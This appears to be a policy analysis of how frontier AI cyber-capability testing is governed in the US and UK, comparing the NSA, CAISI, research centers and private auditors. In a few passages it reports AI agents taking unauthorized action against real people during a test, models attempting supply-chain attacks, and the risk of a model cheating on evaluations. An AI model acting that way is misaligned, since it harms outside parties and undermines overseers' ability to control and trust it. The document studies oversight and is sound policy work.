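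That changed in June. A week after Trump signed the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the center. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote a letter about the reported order to stop publishing. He praised the NSA's expertise and did not object to its new role, but he asked the White House to let the two agencies work together, with CAISI publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports on security flaws in Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid them.

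The center did publish at least one more assessment, on July 23. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether a model that is told about a flaw can build a complete attack from it. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the best closed American models at hacking. This result suited an administration that wants to stay ahead of China, so its publication doesn't show that the center could have published an unwelcome finding about an American model. NIST also continued some public testing work. Later that month, it announced a program that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

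The center lost two directors during the year and still had no permanent one in November. The government hired the first in April and fired that person within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while keeping his main job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center's budget is $10 million a year, and OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, has urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

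By October the center had its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce Department official said that the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the department.

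In November two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these officials were anonymous, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. But people in both the White House and the Commerce Department gave broadly consistent accounts, so the line of command has probably changed in practice.

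Supporters of the change think it could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. Cairncross is one of the officials the NSA's director must consult, so he could bring the center's findings into that decision. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress results that embarrass AI companies. The center is still separate from the NSA but now has few of the features that would let it contradict the agency in public.

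### The British institute

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its annual budget is roughly $80 million, about eight times CAISI's. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the British government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

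The contrast is sharpest in what the institute publishes. It published 18 blog posts from mid-June to the end of October 2026, after CAISI reportedly received its order. Some were only announcements, but others could have annoyed the companies whose cooperation the institute needs. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people install.

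The institute also published bad news about itself, which a tester concerned only with its reputation would have had reason to withhold. During a routine cyber test, AI agents under its supervision took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed this, described changes to its security in October, and later that month examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

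AISI is not completely separate from users. It has worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its staff also spent two weeks using frontier models to look for security mistakes in their own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. This gives it a small, defensive interest in having good models. A bigger potential conflict is that the government that funds it calls AI "central" to its plans for national renewal, so the institute works for a promoter of the technology, as the Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff did. It also relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Its publication record is good evidence that it has been independent so far, but no minister is publicly known to have tried to stop it from publishing.

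### The White House task force

Since October, the most senior coordinator of American AI policy has been Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Trump put Clayton in charge of a new group called the Super Intelligence Force. It held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, but that is his inference.

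Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense and a vice chair of the group, is building a system for AI companies to warn the government about break-ins, hacks and failures of their safeguards. At least two of the group's four leaders therefore come from departments that use the models. These leaders may well understand the dangers better than other officials, but companies will be reporting their products' weaknesses to people whose agencies could exploit those weaknesses.

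The group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, and in November the Associated Press found that the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping the voluntary safety promises they made in September. The group asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and how to control AI models and hold someone accountable for them. The group has until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

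## How could testing of frontier cyber capability be kept independent?

The White House task force could leave the NSA to judge AI models or recommend giving some of the work to another body. Either way, AI testers have more to guard against than testers of weapons and drugs. A military service that has ordered a gun mainly has reason to pass a bad one, so outsiders know to look for leniency. An agency that hacks could gain by rating a model too low or too high, or by rating it correctly and withholding what it found.

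### What a hacking agency could gain

These are only incentives, and no public evidence shows that the NSA has acted on any of them.

The NSA could understate a model's danger to keep using it. The "covered" label doesn't stop anyone from buying a model, but a finding of serious danger can lead other officials to restrict it. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the export controls on it. The president's June memorandum also directs security agencies to adopt AI quickly. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum also directs them to build deeper partnerships with AI companies. A harsh tester might lose those companies' goodwill. If the NSA were understating danger, its scores would be lower than other testers' scores for the models it uses, but not for other models. It might also raise its threshold shortly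 before a big purchase.

Overstating the danger would bring the NSA more unreleased models, and its hackers could learn to use them before defenders had them. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during the review, but the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the details are still open to negotiation. The best evidence would be complete logs from the review period, which would show whether staff ran only the planned tests or also tried the model on foreign networks. If "covered" models did no better in outside tests than models without the label, that would also suggest the agency had overstated the danger.

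The agency could also stay silent about flaws found in testing. Hacking tests often use real software, so a model may find a flaw that nobody knew about. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, and IAPS, a think tank, says the Treasury leads it and consults the NSA. The NSA could send a new flaw there, submit it to the interagency process that decides which flaws to disclose, or tell nobody. A dated record of every flaw found in testing, and of when the manufacturer was told, would let an inspector check whether the agency had withheld any.

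A second tester evaluating the same models would help detect wrong ratings. Suppose the two testers disagree about six models. If the disagreements were honest mistakes, equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3 percent. Six disagreements in the same direction would therefore be good evidence of a consistent difference between the testers, but not of a bad motive, since the NSA might rate every model higher because it knows better attacks. Few companies make frontier models, and most of their models won't be close to the threshold, so six disagreements could take years to accumulate.

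### The case for the NSA

Measuring how well a model hacks takes hacking skill. The tester has to tell whether an attack is new, whether it would get past real defenses, and whether a failed attempt reflects the model's limits or a badly built test. The NSA employs people who do this kind of work every day.

The agency also has secret intelligence about threats. A model is especially dangerous if it supplies the one skill that a hostile group lacks. Suppose a foreign service can break into power companies but can't move from their office computers to the machines that control the grid. A model that is mediocre overall but good at that step would be a serious problem, and a tester who hadn't seen that intelligence might give it a reassuring score.

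Secrecy also has practical value. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the system but grants that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The NSA already has secure buildings for such material and for unreleased models that foreign spies would like to steal. The CSIS think tank report *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* mentions accounts that Mythos was able to breach the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. If those accounts are right, no uncleared laboratory could have run the test. The NSA also has a strong reason to take the result seriously because it protects such systems.

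A new civilian laboratory would also be slow to set up, because it would have to hire specialists, get them security clearances and build secure rooms. CSIS reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. A laboratory that opened in 2029 would miss the period that matters most, even if it were perfectly independent.

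The NSA's computing power is a weaker argument for having it do the testing, because even the British institute's hardest test cost little to run. But a classified test may require the tester to run secret models on its own machines, which would take much more equipment.

### The critics' case, and the replies

Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role, and that the public can't use freedom of information requests to get the criteria or the results. The NSA's defenders can answer that the congressional intelligence committees can ask for classified briefings, and that GAO can audit an agency at Congress's request even if an executive order doesn't mention GAO. Both answers are correct, but intelligence agencies have often resisted GAO's audits, and committee members who hear something alarming in a classified briefing can't easily repeat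 it.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review models before release and keep its test methods secret, but she wants it to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. Export-control rules did something similar for decades. They listed key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computers, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

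Hacking ability is harder to define than key length, which anyone can look up. GPT-6 Astra's results varied widely from one test to another. A public description would still give developers a rough idea of where they stood. Some members of Congress think one is feasible. The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill on reporting AI accidents, would have a cabinet secretary set capability thresholds by regulation.

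Another complaint is that one official has too much authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu, points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider able to catch mistakes. Supporters of the order can reply that a model that meets the standard only receives a label, and that the order states it does not authorize any licensing.

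Events in June weakened that reply. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after negotiations the public could not follow. Five Democratic senators described these events in an August letter, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). They accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but warned that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models.

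The Commerce Department, not the NSA, gave that order, and it relied on export law rather than the new framework. But a developer that has seen a rival's products shut down over an undisclosed security finding is unlikely to treat the NSA's requests as optional.

Some developers may also be reluctant to let the NSA test their models. Ropes & Gray suggests that a foreign company could face trouble at home for giving its model to an American signals intelligence agency. A civilian tester would ease that worry but not remove it, since foreign governments might assume that the NSA would see the results anyway.

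### Five ways to divide the work

The table compares five designs on the six features of independence. The column for a defense test office shows the features it would have if Congress copied the law governing the weapons test office.

| Feature | Current system | Civilian tester with a statute | Federally funded research centers | Defense test office | Private assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
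| Line of command | Defense Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Pentagon sponsor | Defense Secretary | Own managers, with developers as clients |
| Appointment and removal | President can replace the NSA director | President could probably fire the head | Each center's parent organization chooses | President could fire the head but must tell Congress why | Owners or board choose |
| Budget and staff | Large agency, but no new money in the order | $20 million a year in a House bill | Pentagon contract | Pentagon budget | Developers' fees |
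| Access to data | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Whatever Congress requires | Through the sponsor | Legal right to Pentagon records only | Set by contract |
| Right to publish | No duty to publish | Congress could guarantee it | Usually needs the sponsor's consent | Must report to Congress, with an unclassified version | Set by contract |
| Power to block | None on paper | Only if Congress grants it | None | None over commercial releases | None |

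### Keeping the NSA but limiting its discretion

The least disruptive reform would leave the tests with the NSA and change the review procedure. De Mooy proposes a maximum length for each review, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Every review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. Each year, the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

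The president could order most of this without Congress, and a successor could cancel it just as easily. The annual figures would make it harder to label too many models without anyone noticing, but they would not reveal a flaw the NSA had kept to itself.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, would go further and take standard-setting away from the agency. His bill, S. 5061, would create a board based at NIST to write the evaluations that determine which models count as frontier. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model, including its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), at least 21 days before release. A company that refused would risk a fine of at least $100,000 a day while the model was on sale. The minimum fine would total $36.5 million over a year, which the largest AI companies could afford.

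*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, finds several gaps in the bill. A company could release its model after 21 days even if the NSA had not finished testing or had found something alarming, and the bill has no process for settling disputes about results. The bill does address the failure to disclose flaws. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) says it would modernize how the government identifies and discloses AI-related weaknesses.

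The board would reduce the concentration of authority only if it had the right experts of its own. NIST lacked them when it approved the NSA's random-number generator. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

### A civilian tester with its own law

CAISI exists because a Commerce Secretary chose to have it, and a later one could close it. Several bills would put it into law. On June 25, the House science committee unanimously approved one by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, up from the at most $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would have exceeded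 the British institute's budget, and another to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Authorization only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

A Senate bill, S. 3952, by Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, would also establish the center in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. In October Cantwell released a broader plan that would make NIST's standards binding and require continuous testing by the government and outside groups. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide said that tests involving nuclear or biological weapons might need national security expertise, while outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators. By that reasoning, tests of hacking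 ability probably need both national security expertise and outside groups.

A law that only established CAISI would stop a secretary from abolishing it by memo but would not fix its other weaknesses. To check the NSA, the center would also need the right to publish, the right to see the relevant intelligence, and cleared staff who could understand it. Borrowing NSA employees would be the quickest way to get such staff, but some specialists would have to be permanent, so that not all of them expected to return to the NSA.

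Congress could also give a civilian body the power to block a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering such a power in September. An earlier bill, described in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations unless its developer took part in an Energy Department testing program. Violators would be fined $1 million a day. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which use AI in their own research, so the bill would create another tester that is also a user.

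None of these bills is close to becoming law. On the day of the September accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### Research centers as assessors

Under the Federation of American Scientists' October proposal, the Pentagon would name federally funded research centers as outside assessors without waiting for Congress. Liu suggests four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, cleared engineers and Pentagon contracts, so they could start sooner than a new agency. Government officials with clearances would still make the final decision, much as they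 do when outside assessors examine the security of cloud services.

Liu argues that these centers have no stake in the outcome because their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the user, since all four work mainly for the Defense Department, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor that embarrassed the NSA would be criticizing its main customer or an agency that works closely with that customer. A sponsor can also cut off a center quickly, as Hegseth's 2025 memo showed when it stopped work under another of the institute's contracts.

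The proposal would therefore do more to catch honest errors than to resist pressure. It would resist pressure better if an agency outside the Pentagon sponsored the centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues for a new center under the Commerce Department. But that laboratory would also help promote American AI exports, which would give it a different reason to be lenient. CSIS suggests a new research center that would study models after release, with access to their training data, algorithms and weights. Such a center could check the NSA's earlier judgments without delaying releases.

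Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. De Mooy says roughly 100 organizations have this access, and outsiders don't know how officials chose them.

### A test office inside the Defense Department

Congress could instead give the NSA a version of the Pentagon's weapons test office. The new office's director would approve the NSA's test plans, examine the agency's records and report to Congress. This office could see more of the NSA's conduct than the other alternatives could, because its access to records could cover session logs and lists of flaws as well as scores. The office's staff could handle classified material, and the Pentagon office's red teams already know how to attack military networks.

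However, the office would share a superior with the NSA, and the 2025 cuts showed that this superior can shrink a test office without changing the law that governs it. Congress would therefore have to set a minimum staff from the start. The office would also lack the weapons office's main source of leverage, a rule that delays full-rate production, because AI companies don't need the Pentagon's permission to sell to the public. Congress could instead bar the NSA from using a new model in operations until the office had reported. This would delay the agency with the conflict of interest without delaying the company.

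### Private assessors

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight in the September accord. In December they added deadlines. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by January 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors could therefore start work before there are standards to audit against. The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

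Developers also pay the laboratories that test encryption, but NIST writes the standard, accredits the laboratories and reviews every report. The accord's deadlines provide for nothing similar. About two weeks before the companies signed the accord, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to require independent audits against government standards. In its letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition argued that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow. Diana Kelley of the security company Noma said in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that without clear thresholds and real consequences, a voluntary process could reassure people "without materially reducing risk".

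Some AI companies also let evaluators from outside organizations work inside the company. An embedded evaluator can notice things that a visitor with a fixed list of tests would miss, such as a model's behavior during training or a safeguard that engineers switched off to meet a deadline. But the company grants this access and can end it. The contract determines whether the evaluator can publish over the company's objections. If the company can delete passages from a report, the evaluator should at least be free to disclose the deletions.

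Congress could make private assessors more independent. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It grew out of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have CAISI license the auditors. A developer that failed to report a hazard the auditors found would face a $1 million penalty. Industry critics called the auditing regime "aggressive", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

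Leading AI companies prefer a self-regulatory body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers and disciplines them. The law firm King & Spalding says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and can overrule it. An AI version without a similar government supervisor would be much weaker.

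All these arrangements deal mainly with the developer's conflict of interest. An auditor hired by OpenAI checks OpenAI and has no right to ask why the NSA labeled a model or what the agency did with a flaw. Private assessors could still help by publishing scores for others to compare with the NSA's, if the agency ever disclosed them.

### One model, thirty days

Suppose a company finishes a model called Heron, which can break into a well-defended network in most attempts. During testing, Heron also finds an unknown flaw in software that thousands of companies use for remote access. The table compares the current system with a civilian alternative that combines several of the proposals. No current bill contains the whole alternative.

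| Question | Current system | Civilian alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The NSA director, in secret | A NIST board, which publishes the categories but not the test details |
| Who runs the test? | The NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | CAISI, with advice from NSA specialists |
| Who sees a bad result? | The NSA and officials it informs; the company "as appropriate" | The company, the NSA, CISA and committees of Congress |
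| Who can delay release? | On paper, only the company; in practice, also the Commerce Department | The company, or the Commerce Department if it names its legal power in writing |
| Who tells Congress or the public? | Nobody has to | CAISI, in a classified report within the 30 days and a public summary later |

Thirty days is enough time for a serious test, but not for many repeats. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the British institute's hardest range took 42.6 hours. Twelve consecutive runs of that length would take about 21 days, the whole period in Warner's bill. A tester with enough computers could run them at the same time, but staff would still need to read the records to check whether Heron had cheated.

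On day 8, Heron finds the flaw. Under the current system, the NSA decides whether to tell anyone, and the company may not know Heron found it. In the civilian system, CAISI would record the date and tell the clearinghouse, because it has no use for the flaw as a weapon. The NSA would learn of the flaw from the clearinghouse and could still argue for secrecy, but the other agencies would know the flaw existed.

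By day 20, it is clear that Heron exceeds the threshold. The NSA director can label it "covered" without showing the company the evidence. If the agency then asks for two more weeks, the company has to guess what will happen if it refuses. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 in June after talks with the administration, and De Mooy notes that nobody had defined when the review period began, what could extend it or what happened when it ended. The public couldn't tell a delay for safety from a delay for the NSA's convenience. In the civilian system, the company would get written reasons and a few days to answer them. If the NSA disagreed with CAISI, Congress would see both opinions.

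Under the current system, the company can give Heron to its trusted partners on day 30 unless someone has persuaded it to wait. Under the alternative, it can do so unless the Commerce Department has issued a written order.

The alternative could still go wrong. The NSA might know of an attack method that makes Heron far more dangerous than CAISI's tests suggest, and keep quiet to protect the method. CAISI might also have too few cleared staff to finish on time, in which case a partly tested model would be released by default on day 31. If the law instead made companies wait for CAISI to finish, a staff shortage could delay every new model, as it delayed encryption certificates for more than a year.
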